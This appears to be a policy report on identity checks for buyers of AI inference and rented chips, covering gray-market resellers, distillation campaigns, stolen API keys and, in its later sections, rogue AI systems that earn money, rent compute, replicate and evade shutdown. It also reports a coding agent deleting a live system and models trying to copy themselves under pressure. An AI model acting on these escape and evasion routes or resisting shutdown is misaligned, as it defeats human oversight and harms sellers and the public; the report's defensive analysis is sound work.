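| Thief of an API key | The key's rightful owner | Probably nobody |

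Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs other companies' models through its Bedrock service. When a customer uses Claude through Bedrock, each request goes to AWS, and Anthropic may see little or none of it, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS of how Chinese companies gain access to American models. AWS has the customer's contact and payment details, so it has still checked the account, but it promises not to share customers' text with the models' developers. A buyer who uses Claude through both Anthropic and AWS will therefore look like two smaller customers.

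Middlemen also resell the use of rented chips. A company can rent a hundred machines, run an open-weight model on them and sell the output by the token. This is an ordinary business, but the chip provider has checked only that company and knows nothing about its customers.

Routing services such as OpenRouter give programmers a single connection to many companies' models and send each request to whichever company is cheapest or still working. They can do this under their own credentials, so a request from a barred firm looks like any other request from OpenRouter. The routing service has records that would connect the request to the firm, but CNAS points out that it doesn't have to share them. It also spreads one customer's requests over several model companies, none of which sees the total.

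Gray-market resellers sell access without the model company's permission. The largest serve China, where Anthropic and OpenAI don't sell, and people there call them transfer stations. They use accounts held under false or borrowed names, or other people's keys, to forward their customers' requests to the model company. CNAS reports that the top Claude reseller on Chinese shopping sites has made more than 50,000 sales. Another operator lists "ban cost" among its normal business expenses, so it budgets for replacing accounts that model companies close.

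Someone who steals an API key doesn't need an account, because the seller attributes every request made with the key to a real customer who has passed whatever checks the seller makes.

### Three Chinese laboratories and 24,000 accounts

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude, which means training their own weaker models on its answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones, but these companies had no permission to use Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

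| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of other answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions | Shared payment methods and synchronised timing; request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and use of tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
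| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched its public product plans |

Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence. Besides the metadata, it compared internet addresses, and in some cases other companies told it they had seen the same people on their own systems. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

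The three companies reached Claude through commercial proxy services, which spread their requests across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and mixed the training requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, the service replaced it.

Anthropic has an interest in this story because it competes with all three companies and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for chip export controls, which it supports. Outsiders can't inspect the metadata. The White House made a similar accusation in April, in a memo about China-based users hiding behind proxy accounts, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. In September, a joint advisory from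 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The advisory makes Anthropic's account more credible, although the agencies may have relied partly on the AI companies' data.

The 16.5 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each for the entire campaign. A programmer with a coding agent could make that many requests in a few days. Spending per account was also ordinary. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher cited by CNAS, estimates that the three companies got between 150 and 400 billion tokens, or 6 to 17 million per account. Even if these were all output tokens at Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million, each account would have spent $250 to $670 in total. Anthropic's lowest standard tier now allows $500 a month, so a cap on each account would have caught very little.

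Some accounts were busier than the average. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, or at least 3,400 per account. The accounts also carried other customers' requests, which Anthropic's count leaves out. But even several thousand exchanges would not make an account stand out from those of ordinary software companies.

The same kind of request repeated across many accounts did stand out. Anthropic gives the example of an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless on its own but suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In response, Anthropic built classifiers to detect such patterns and tools to detect accounts acting together. It began sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud companies and the authorities, and started working on ways to make Claude's answers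 less useful for training without making them worse for customers. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which buyers had most often used to set up false accounts.

### Larger campaigns after February

These measures didn't end the campaigns. In June, Anthropic told US senators that people linked to Alibaba had made nearly 29 million exchanges through about 25,000 false accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026). In September, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, ThePrint reports. The periods overlap, so the two figures can't be added. Anthropic counted nearly 200 million exchanges across five campaigns, according to the French news report *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller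 Claude* (Begeek, 2026). That is about twelve times the February total, though some of the increase may come from better detection.

The method also seems to have changed, judging by the later figures. The Alibaba requests peaked at nearly 3 million a day, from more than 3,500 accounts.

| Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April to 5 June, whole period | 29 million | 25,000 | about 26 |
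| Busiest day, May to July | 3 million | 3,500 | about 860 |

A limit of 100 exchanges a day would not have affected the average account in the first row. On the busiest day, it would have cut the total number of exchanges by almost nine-tenths, unless Alibaba had opened more accounts, which it evidently knew how to do. The limit would also stop many honest programmers, since one coding job can take an agent hundreds of steps.

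According to ThePrint, Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly generated some of the newer traffic by passing their own customers' live conversations to Claude, and kept the answers as training data. Real people wrote those requests, so their content would have been much harder to distinguish from normal use than a repeated instruction. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), summarising a report in The Hacker News, adds that buyers used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys as well as false accounts.

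The NSA, CISA and FBI describe Chinese companies that get access to AI models through the model companies' own APIs, cloud companies, routing services and transfer stations, and switch automatically when one route closes. These companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. A flat monthly subscription costs the same however much the subscriber uses within its limits, so the agencies advise sellers to compare each subscriber's usage with the price paid and to look for new accounts that reach their usage limits immediately.

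According to CNAS's study, no company sees the whole of such a campaign, because model companies have good evidence only about customers of their own APIs, and cloud companies only about customers of their own platforms. A transfer station can disguise most of that evidence by supplying a false customer, routing traffic through other countries and mixing in ordinary requests, but it can't hide the content of a request, because the model has to process it.

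### Prices and size of the gray market

Nobody has published a reliable total for the gray market. The best recent figures come from two security companies that sell protection against the problem they describe.

Okta, which makes login software, found sellers offering AI subscriptions at 70 to 90 percent below the official price. One service charged 5 to 15 percent of the official price per token. It told customers it could do this by collecting the free credit that cloud companies give new accounts. In July 2026, AWS offered each new customer $100, and up to $100 more for completing certain activities. Start-up programmes offer much more, up to $350,000 at Google and $100,000 at Anthropic. A second service claimed to be reselling start-up credit of this kind.

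Matching a day's output from one rented eight-chip machine takes $5,700 of Claude tokens. At 5 to 15 percent of that price, the tokens would cost $285 to $855, less than renting the machine. However, a reseller that depended on free credits of $100 to $200 per account would need 29 to 57 new accounts a day to supply them. To match 1,000 chips, it would need 3,500 to 7,100 a day. Free credits are therefore a poor source for a large buyer, though they can support a cheap service for individuals.

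The two services that Okta measured had accidentally published their user counts, and each had fewer than 1,000 users. Okta believes the Chinese-language sellers are more numerous and much larger. Buyers also take risks. A reseller can read every request that passes through it and may sell the text. A buyer who pays for a month may lose access within a week, and one seller whom Okta contacted was a fraud.

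Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a bigger trade that uses stolen keys. In cases it investigated, thieves connected a key to a transfer station within minutes of finding it, and the victims' bills approached $1 million before anyone noticed. Unit 42 estimates that transfer stations can make tens of millions of requests a day, costing victims hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the dollar figure is also daily, one busy station handles about as much inference as several hundred rented chips.

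Unit 42 works for companies that have already suffered a serious theft, so its cases are probably much larger than typical. Okta's cases are probably smaller than average, because its researchers looked mostly at services that advertise in English. The two accounts are compatible, but neither shows how much inference the gray market delivers in total or how much of it goes to people who mean harm. Unit 42 says that many of the customers are developers looking for a lower price.

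### Paying for one model and getting another

Academics use these services too. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) started with 2,113 papers with published code from two leading conferences. Ninety-two of the projects used a commercial model through an API, and 21 of those went through an unofficial service. The researchers then searched for other projects that used the same addresses, and repeated the search until they found no new services. They found 17 services and 187 papers, mostly by authors in places such as China where the official services are restricted. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished.

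The team tested three of the services in depth, with eight models at each. It sent each of these 24 endpoints a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models, a technique called fingerprinting. Eleven of the 24 (46 percent) matched a different model from the one advertised. Three more matched the right one, but with answers unusually far from those of the official service. On models whose identity the team already knew, the method wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest cases. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false flag on average.

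In about half of the failures, the customer seems to have received a much weaker model. Two services advertised GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, but returned answers that most resembled those of a small open-weight Chinese model. In four other cases, the fingerprint matched a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, which looks more like carelessness than fraud. Passing the fingerprint test didn't guarantee quality. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three services but answered only about 37 percent of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84 percent through Google. Zhang and colleagues don't extend these results to the other 14 services, and fingerprinting can't prove which model is behind an endpoint.

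The gray market is less useful to buyers who need the best models, because resellers may substitute other models. An anonymous person who pays for a frontier model may get one they could have run on a rented machine. A large buyer faces less risk because it can run the same tests as the researchers and change suppliers. The 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba did reach Claude, since that figure comes from Anthropic's own records.

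### The theft from METR

A thief with a stolen key can bypass identity checks even if the seller vetted the original buyer properly. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, works closely with the leading AI companies and is well known to them. In March 2026, thieves stole one of its API keys from a researcher's server that a software fault had left open to the internet. They used about $600,000 worth of tokens over three weeks (METR, 2026). The model company had given METR the credit for free, so METR lost no money.

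The thieves used nearly $29,000 of tokens a day on average, about what five rented eight-chip machines would produce at Claude Fable 5.2 prices. That bill would have alarmed most small organisations, but METR regularly runs very large tests and was used to odd error messages from its suppliers. Its internal dashboard didn't show rate-limited requests to everyone. Nobody had to pay an invoice, and keys of that kind couldn't be given a spending limit at the time.

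A seller that compares each customer's usage with that customer's past usage would also have had trouble spotting the theft, because METR's use was normally heavy and irregular and the theft looked like another evaluation. METR found it only after realising that a large increase in usage didn't come from any of its tests. Identity checks may even make such a theft easier to miss, since a seller has less reason to question heavy use by a customer it trusts.

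The stolen key gave access only to public models. METR keeps keys to unreleased models, and to models without their usual safeguards, behind stricter controls, and believes the thieves got none of those keys. In May, a second group of attackers probed its systems, possibly seeking access to frontier models, and apparently failed. As AI companies restrict their most dangerous models to approved organisations, those organisations' keys become more valuable to thieves.

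Small customers can lose a lot too. A three-person team in Mexico normally spent about $180 a month on AI services. In February, someone used the team's stolen API key to run up a bill of $82,000 in two days, as Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. Google reportedly offered no reduction. Few kinds of misuse are easier to detect than a bill 455 times the usual monthly amount, but detection only helps if a person or an automated system then stops the spending.

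Thieves have also used stolen access to attack others. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole several companies' AI keys and used one of them for about three weeks to break into other organisations, including a French retail chain. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the attackers' low costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency also warned that AI agents can find a forgotten key in minutes. An attacker can therefore use stolen inference to search for more keys.

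The warning lists both open-weight models and illegal resellers as sources of cheap inference. If governments closed every transfer station, some of these attackers would presumably rent a machine and run an open-weight model instead. They would lose access to the strongest models but could probably continue their attacks because, according to the agency, they exploit old and familiar weaknesses.

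### Making resellers identify their customers

Model companies could require authorised resellers and routing services to check their customers. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have made American cloud companies impose a similar duty on their foreign resellers, but a model company could put the requirement in its contracts without waiting for a law. Routing services would have reason to agree, since they depend on access to American models. A reseller could attach a permanent code number to each user's requests instead of handing over names. The model company could then see how much each user consumed and ask the reseller to investigate a particular user.

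This duty would inconvenience programmers who use a routing service to avoid opening an account with every model company. It would also weaken the privacy that cloud companies promise their customers, though a code number reveals much less than the text of a request. The duty would work mainly against buyers who hide among a lawful reseller's customers. Transfer stations would ignore it because their customers pay them for concealment.

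Governments can prosecute transfer station operators only where they can reach them. CNAS describes a civil case that Microsoft brought in December 2024 against the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. CNAS suggests pressing governments where transfer stations are concentrated and having FinCEN warn banks about payments to them, but acknowledges that operators can close down and reappear under another name.

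### Short-lived keys and spending caps

Okta and Unit 42 recommend replacing permanent API keys with temporary ones. The customer's program proves its identity to a login service and receives a credential that permits only certain actions and expires after a short time, perhaps an hour. Once it expires, someone who finds it in a file can't use it, which would help against thieves who search published code for forgotten keys.

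Short-lived credentials would help less against someone who has broken into the customer's computer. The thieves in METR's case gave themselves lasting access to the server, so they could probably have collected a new credential each time the old one expired. A gray-market reseller with its own false accounts wouldn't be affected, since the login service would treat it as the rightful customer. A seller can also restrict a key to internet addresses the customer has listed, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Cyber. Thieves would then have to send every request through the victim's network, where the victim has a better chance of noticing.

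Okta also wants AI companies to require a passkey, a login secret tied to a device, from everyone who signs up. It argues that this would make mass registration too expensive and says it hasn't yet seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud it tracks. This is weak evidence of how well the requirement would work, because Okta sells passkey systems and fraudsters have little reason to use passkeys while other services don't require them.

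Default spending caps are simpler. If the Mexican team's account had stopped automatically at five times its usual bill, the thief could have spent at most $900 instead of $82,000. Matching the output of 1,000 rented chips, which would cost about $709,000 a day at Claude Fable 5.2 prices, would then take nearly 800 new stolen keys every day, each with the same $900 cap. Without caps, about seventeen keys would be enough if each yielded about $41,000 a day, as the team's did.

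Caps do much less for large customers. A limit high enough for METR's biggest evaluations would have let most of the theft through. METR has since added spending alerts where its suppliers allow them and now monitors its keys for unusual use, which suits a large customer better than a fixed cap. Thieves who take over an administrator's account, not just a key, can also remove the limit and turn off the alerts, as Unit 42 has seen them do. Sellers could guard against this by delaying any increase in the limit for a day or requiring a second person to approve it.

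A cap can also hurt an honest customer by shutting down a small company's product when it suddenly becomes popular. Many sellers therefore set no limit and send a bill afterwards. An alert at twice the customer's normal usage and a stop at ten times would avoid most of these shutdowns. Customers could choose other figures, but those who never looked at the settings would still have some protection.

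### Sharing evidence between companies

Closing one account does little to stop a buyer who has five routes to the same models, so most proposals include some exchange of evidence. CNAS recommends a forum where AI companies, cloud companies and routing services would share signs of distillation as they appear. Its model is the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members exchange hashes of terrorist images and videos. A hash is a short code calculated from a file or text, and it is hard to recover the original from the code. Two companies could compare hashes of suspicious requests and discover that they have the same customer without showing each other any text.

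An ordinary hash changes completely if the sender alters one word, and the distillation campaigns varied their requests. The forum would therefore need a type of hash that gives similar codes for similar texts. Such hashes reveal a little more about the content, and the codes for unrelated texts will sometimes match.

American law makes companies cautious about sharing information with each other. The Stored Communications Act restricts what a service may disclose about its customers' messages and records. It has an exception for protecting the service's own property, but it is unsettled whether that covers routine sharing across an industry. Antitrust law is a smaller obstacle. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, and CNAS wants them to issue similar guidance for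 distillation. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, already lets its members exchange some information, but xAI was not a member in June.

NSA, CISA and FBI recommend the same kind of exchange. They also recommend a more aggressive measure, which is to subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers so that the stolen material is worth less. Unlike a ban, this doesn't immediately alert the buyer that the seller has detected it. But a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it, and so couldn't appeal. That seems harder to justify than a mistaken ban, especially if the customer relies on the answers for medical or legal work.

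### H.R. 8283

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, on 22 April. According to CNAS, which supports the bill, it would have the State Department regularly assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of the organisations behind them. Officials would then have to decide formally whether to put each organisation on the Entity List, and the government could impose sanctions that block its property and payments. Like the Remote Access Security Act, the bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

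China's government rejects the accusation behind the bill. Much of the evidence also comes from American companies that compete with the accused, which is a fairness problem. A company could lose its American suppliers and banks over request metadata it has never seen. A public list could reduce this danger if the State Department had to publish its reasons and hear appeals.

The size of the harm is also uncertain. CNAS admits that nobody can measure how much distillation has helped Chinese models. A proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and nobody outside the companies has the data to do it. The think tank still considers the circumstantial evidence strong enough to act on, including the effort that Chinese companies put into the campaigns. That effort shows that they value the access, but it doesn't show how far behind they would be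 without it.

The bill might also do less than its title suggests. The Entity List restricts exports, and the Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't currently treat answering a request through a model API as an export. Listing a transfer station would deter some suppliers, but an American company might still be able to serve it lawfully. Blocking sanctions would prohibit such sales to the organisations they name, and CNAS also wants the president to use emergency powers to bar American companies from selling inference to designated foreign buyers. Under either measure, the seller would still have to recognise the buyer behind a false account. The bill defines its targets by their links to countries of concern, so it would not apply to an anonymous individual or an ordinary criminal group that buys from the same resellers.

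## An AI system as the buyer

A person or company was responsible for almost every purchase described so far, even when software placed the order. An AI system might also buy for itself, or for an owner who started it and then stopped monitoring it.

The sixth premise, that the seller acts before the buyer gets what it wants, also applies differently to a rogue AI system, because it needs chips for as long as it runs.

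### Whose purchase it is

The simplest case is an agent that spends a verified person's money with permission. OpenAI's Dots are agents that keep working on standing tasks while the user is away. Since 2 December 2026, they have been available worldwide to subscribers of the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that American subscribers approve a Dot's purchases through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet. Dots can also sign in to websites with the user's stored passwords, Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up*. If a Dot rented a GPU this way, the subscriber would be the customer and the right person for the seller to check, because the subscriber approved the purchase and pays for it.

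A person who gives an agent permission to act may still not pay attention to what it does. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in security, open-source investigation and AI safety. They found that as agents prove useful, the people in charge review their work less critically and lose track of what they have done. An identity check on the account holder would not have prevented one incident they describe, from December 2025, in which an AWS coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

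Responsibility is less clear when an agent has its own cryptocurrency wallet. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) describes agents that could earn money, pay for their own computing and start copies of themselves. It compares several ways of dividing the money. If all the copies share a wallet with the developer, the developer can stop them by withdrawing the funds. If each copy has its own wallet and keeps everything it earns, the developer neither controls the copies nor profits from them. A GPU seller can't tell these arrangements apart because it sees only a funded wallet.

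Courts normally look for a developer, deployer or operator to hold liable. But as of April 2026, no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents, according to *AI Identity* (2026). Qu and colleagues suggest letting courts freeze or seize the agent's own funds, while keeping anyone who materially enables or benefits from the agent liable.

No person is accountable for a rogue AI system that has a copy of its own weights, unless someone helped it. The system may have escaped from a laboratory, a thief may have taken the weights, or the developer may have published them. Such a system can run on any large enough machine, and the company that rents out the machine usually doesn't know which model is on it. But a rogue agent that consists only of instructions and memory has to send its requests to a model API, and the seller can read those requests and stop answering them.

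| Buyer | Whom an identity check finds | Who answers for the purchase | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Dot with permission | The subscriber | The subscriber | The subscriber, OpenAI or the seller |
| An agent with its own wallet | A nominal owner, or nobody | Perhaps the developer or operator | Whoever controls the wallet or the machine |
| A rogue AI system with its weights | A false, stolen or borrowed identity | Nobody, unless a person helped | Each seller, for the copies on its own machines |

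### Identifiers tied to a responsible person

Several proposals would give each agent an identifier that can be traced to a person. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), the user issues a digital authorisation that a seller can verify. It shows that the buyer is an agent acting for a particular person, who has permitted this kind of action. An authorisation for a GPU purchase might limit the agent to one machine and $1,000.

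In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call this link between an AI's action and a human "thin identity" and compare it to know-your-customer rules in banking. They propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which AIs would run but identifiable humans would have to own. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would carry a digital certificate, and the AI in charge could issue narrower permissions to other AIs, such as authority to spend up to $100. After an incident, investigators could follow the certificates back to the company and its owners. Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to adopt A-corps voluntarily, so they discuss legal mandates. A human owner could still be a nominee, like the nominee directors of today's shell companies.

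Official work in the United States is at an earlier stage. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks basic questions, such as what information an agent's identity should contain and whether that identity should last beyond a single task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a November conference session on NIST's next steps.

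China has built a national system for linking AI agents to verified people, scheduled for launch in the third quarter of 2026. He, Shan and colleagues, some of whom work for the agencies involved, explain in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) how the system splits the information. The Ministry of Public Security verifies a person and gives a pseudonym to another agency, the State Information Center, which links the pseudonym to the person's agents. Online services never learn the person's name. A legal authority that wants to trace an agent has to get the pseudonym from the Center and then the name from the ministry. Neither agency can trace an agent on its own, but no technical safeguard prevents the government from doing so by ordering both to cooperate.

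The Center can see which agents belong to the same pseudonym, so it could count one person's agents, which a GPU seller can't do. It can also cut them all off without learning who the person is. But the system verifies each person only once, and that person can then register any number of agents. He et al. point out that every real-name system has produced a market in verified accounts, and they assume this one will too. Someone paid to pass the face check could have a thousand agents registered under their identity. An investigator would correctly trace all of them to that person, who might know nothing about what the agents did.

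A larger difficulty is that a rogue AI system has no reason to reveal that it is an AI. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a business dealing only with agents could demand an identifier from each of them, but one that also deals with other customers would find this harder. GPU sellers also rent machines to people and ordinary programs, and an AI system without an identifier could pass itself off as either. To keep it out, the seller would have to refuse everyone who can't show a verified identity, which means applying customer checks to all buyers. Agent identifiers would therefore mostly help honest agents buy things and help investigators assign responsibility.

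### Earning money, buying chips and copying

METR defined what a self-sustaining system would have to do in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). Without help, it would have to:

1. make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime
2. spend the money on more computing power
3. install itself on new machines and improve itself
4. recognise when a strategy is failing and try another.

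METR's definition did not require the system to steal its own weights, because METR wanted it to cover weights that had already leaked. In 2024 METR developed the idea into a threat model it called rogue replication, in which AI agents gather resources and evade shutdown.

Money is the first obstacle. One agent that Qu and colleagues mention published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At the November price, that would pay for about 45 minutes a day on a machine with eight H200s. But an agent doesn't need a whole machine, and Qu and colleagues cite a reported running cost of about one dollar an hour for an efficient model. That is $168 a week, which the blog income would just cover. In tests published in 2025, the best agent completed only 2.5 percent of freelance projects to a professional standard. Current models are much more capable, and fraud may pay better than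 freelance work.

Earning enough to survive isn't the same as growing. Qu and colleagues' condition for persistence is that new copies start faster than sellers shut old ones down. Suppose each rented machine earns a fixed surplus after rent, and the system spends it all on setting up more machines. In one day, a machine then pays for (surplus ÷ set-up cost) new machines, while sellers close (1 ÷ average survival in days) of the existing ones. The number of machines grows if

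*daily surplus × days a machine survives > cost of setting up a new one*

Customer checks raise the cost on the right, which includes whatever the buyer needs to get past them. Detection reduces the survival time on the left. All the inputs in the table are made up, including the assumed surplus of $100 per machine per day.

| Cost of setting up a machine | Average survival | Surplus over a machine's life | What happens |
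|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 30 days | $3,000 | Machines double about every 10 days |
| $1,000 | 7 days | $700 | Machines die out |
| $5,000 | 30 days | $3,000 | Machines die out |

In the first row, one machine would become 1,250 machines, or 10,000 chips, in about three and a half months. In the other rows, moderately stricter checks or faster detection could turn growth into decline. But a real system could change its methods, or save money from a good month to survive a bad one.

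Some AI safety researchers expect sellers to cut a rogue AI system off from most of the world's supply of computing power, because a larger operation leaves more evidence and attracts more attention. Others doubt that anyone could shut it down completely, because it could rent from sellers that barely check customers, hire people to buy chips, and split itself into groups so that catching one wouldn't expose the others.

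These views are closer than they seem. The world has at least 17 million H100-equivalents, so a system shut out of 99 percent of them would still have 170,000 within reach. Ten thousand chips are a small part of that, but the system would struggle to find that many for rent at once, and 10,000 B300s would rent for $2.6 million a day at November prices. Sellers could probably keep a rogue system from competing with large AI companies for chips, but they would find it much harder to keep it off a few dozen machines.

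### What models have managed in tests

RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, breaks self-replication into separate skills. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying a model onto new machines and keeping access to them. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the know-your-customer checks of financial services. Identity checks were among the harder tasks when the institute published RepliBench in 2025, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups. A real seller might notice the failed attempts that came before a success.

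The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later results for 11 of the 20. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 percent. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, the stage where customer checks would apply, and worse at copying a model onto new machines and staying there. However, the tests were simplified versions of real purchases, and the institute judged that the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory.

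Newer models are better at copying AI models onto other machines. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to break into deliberately weak test machines and set up a working copy of an open-weight model there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6 percent of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 percent. The models took computing power rather than buying it, so the experiment didn't test how they would fare against an identity check.

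The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* still called the evidence on autonomous replication speculative and conflicting. It relied on two studies from 2025, one of them RepliBench. No system in either study gathered resources, avoided detection and expanded for a sustained period without human help. No published test seems to have shown a system doing so yet, but the strongest models of December 2026 are well ahead of those in these studies.

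The UK AI Security Institute found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. In an experiment cited by Air and colleagues, more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when researchers put them under operational pressure and gave them access to a group of machines. A person could also instruct a model to spread.

### Minutes to start, weeks to stop

A buyer can start using rented chips quickly. AWS usually activates an account within minutes, but approving a larger quota takes a couple of days. The buyer then has to copy the model onto the machine. DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 893 GB, takes about two hours to copy at one gigabit per second and 12 minutes at ten. In tests by Air and colleagues, one system made three working copies in succession, on machines in three countries, in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

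GPU sellers don't appear to publish how long they take to detect misuse, so the best available guide is the cases already described, all of which involved model APIs.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| A stolen key ran up an $82,000 bill for a three-person company | Two days |
| Thieves used METR's stolen key | Three weeks |
| Accounts linked to Alibaba sent requests to Claude, by Anthropic's first count | More than six weeks |
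| US agencies issued a joint advisory after Anthropic's first public accusation | About seven months |

Detection would probably take longer for rented chips, because the seller can't read what the customer's model is doing. A rogue system that pays its bills and runs one ordinary machine might never give the seller a reason to investigate.

A seller can suspend an account almost instantly, but deciding to do so is harder because a mistake could shut down a hospital's chatbot. The seller could pause a suspicious machine's internet connection for a day before closing the account. This would preserve the evidence and let an honest customer recover, though it would still interrupt their service.

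After three weeks with one B200 machine, a buyer who only wanted output would already have about 1.7 billion tokens, at the rate in Lambda's test. A rogue AI system would lose its machine, but it would have had three weeks to find another. Its weights can also be stored without a GPU, so the seller would have stopped one copy without destroying the system.

Warnings between sellers therefore matter more when the buyer is an AI system. Suppose a system runs one copy with each of ten sellers, and each seller has a 1-in-30 chance of detecting its copy on any day. If the sellers work separately, the chance that they shut down all ten copies within a week is about one in six million, and the system could replace the lost copies in the meantime. If they share enough information to recognise all ten as soon as one seller detects a copy, they shut down the whole group after three and a half days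 on average. But this works only if the copies have something in common that the sellers can see, such as a payment source, and a careful system would avoid that.

Outside monitors could help a little. Bollinger and colleagues recommend watching for traffic to the companies that run the best models, since an agent using one of those models has to contact the company constantly. This would not reveal a system that runs its own weights on a rented machine. They rate the chances of spotting copies spreading across data centres as low from public information, but high if regulators could see private records. They conclude that monitors using only public information cannot detect such a system in real time or with high confidence.

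Even if sellers were warned quickly, they would be unsure what to do next. Gruetzemacher (2026) points out that researchers have written a great deal about preventing AI systems from escaping human control, but very little about how to respond after one escapes. Sellers would need to know in advance whom to call, who may order a shutdown and how quickly they must act.

### A system with a competent fraudster's abilities

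Suppose a rogue AI system can run scams, forge documents and hold a convincing video call about as well as a competent human fraudster. Today's checks would hardly slow it down if it wanted to rent a single machine, since some sellers ask only for an email address and cryptocurrency.

If every seller required an identity document and a selfie, the AI system would need better forgeries or a person willing to lend it an identity. At $15 an attempt and a 10 percent chance of passing, 125 accounts would cost about $19,000, or about a sixth of the $115,200 it would pay each day to rent 1,000 H200s through them. It would also fail about 1,125 times. Each failure would leave a face, a document image and connection details with a seller, so the risk of exposure would probably be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

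Renting 1,000 chips from one large company would be harder still. A sales team might accept a video call, but a visit to the customer's office would expose the fraud unless someone had set one up. Building a convincing company could take weeks or months, during which other sellers could share information about the buyer.

Checks could therefore restrict such a system considerably. If all the large sellers verified customers and limited unverified ones to one machine, the system would probably have to rely on small sellers and hijacked computers, and would always risk losing machines faster than it could replace them. Today, sellers check too unevenly to have this effect. A system that stayed small could last a long time, and one eight-chip machine is enough to run a few hundred agents.

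### A system far beyond human experts

Now suppose the system is far better than any human expert at persuading people and breaking into computers. No known system can do this, but both abilities are improving. In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and two models have since substantially exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The institute has also found that larger models are more persuasive, though it measured this on political opinions and did not test whether models could persuade sales staff.

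This system wouldn't need to pass identity checks, because it could take over the accounts of customers who already had. It could persuade an employee to approve a quota, or break into the seller's systems and alter its records. It could also earn far more. If each machine earned a surplus of $5,000 a day and lasted a week, a replacement would have to cost more than $35,000 to set up to stop the system from growing. If a replacement cost $5,000, sellers would have to shut down each machine within a day.

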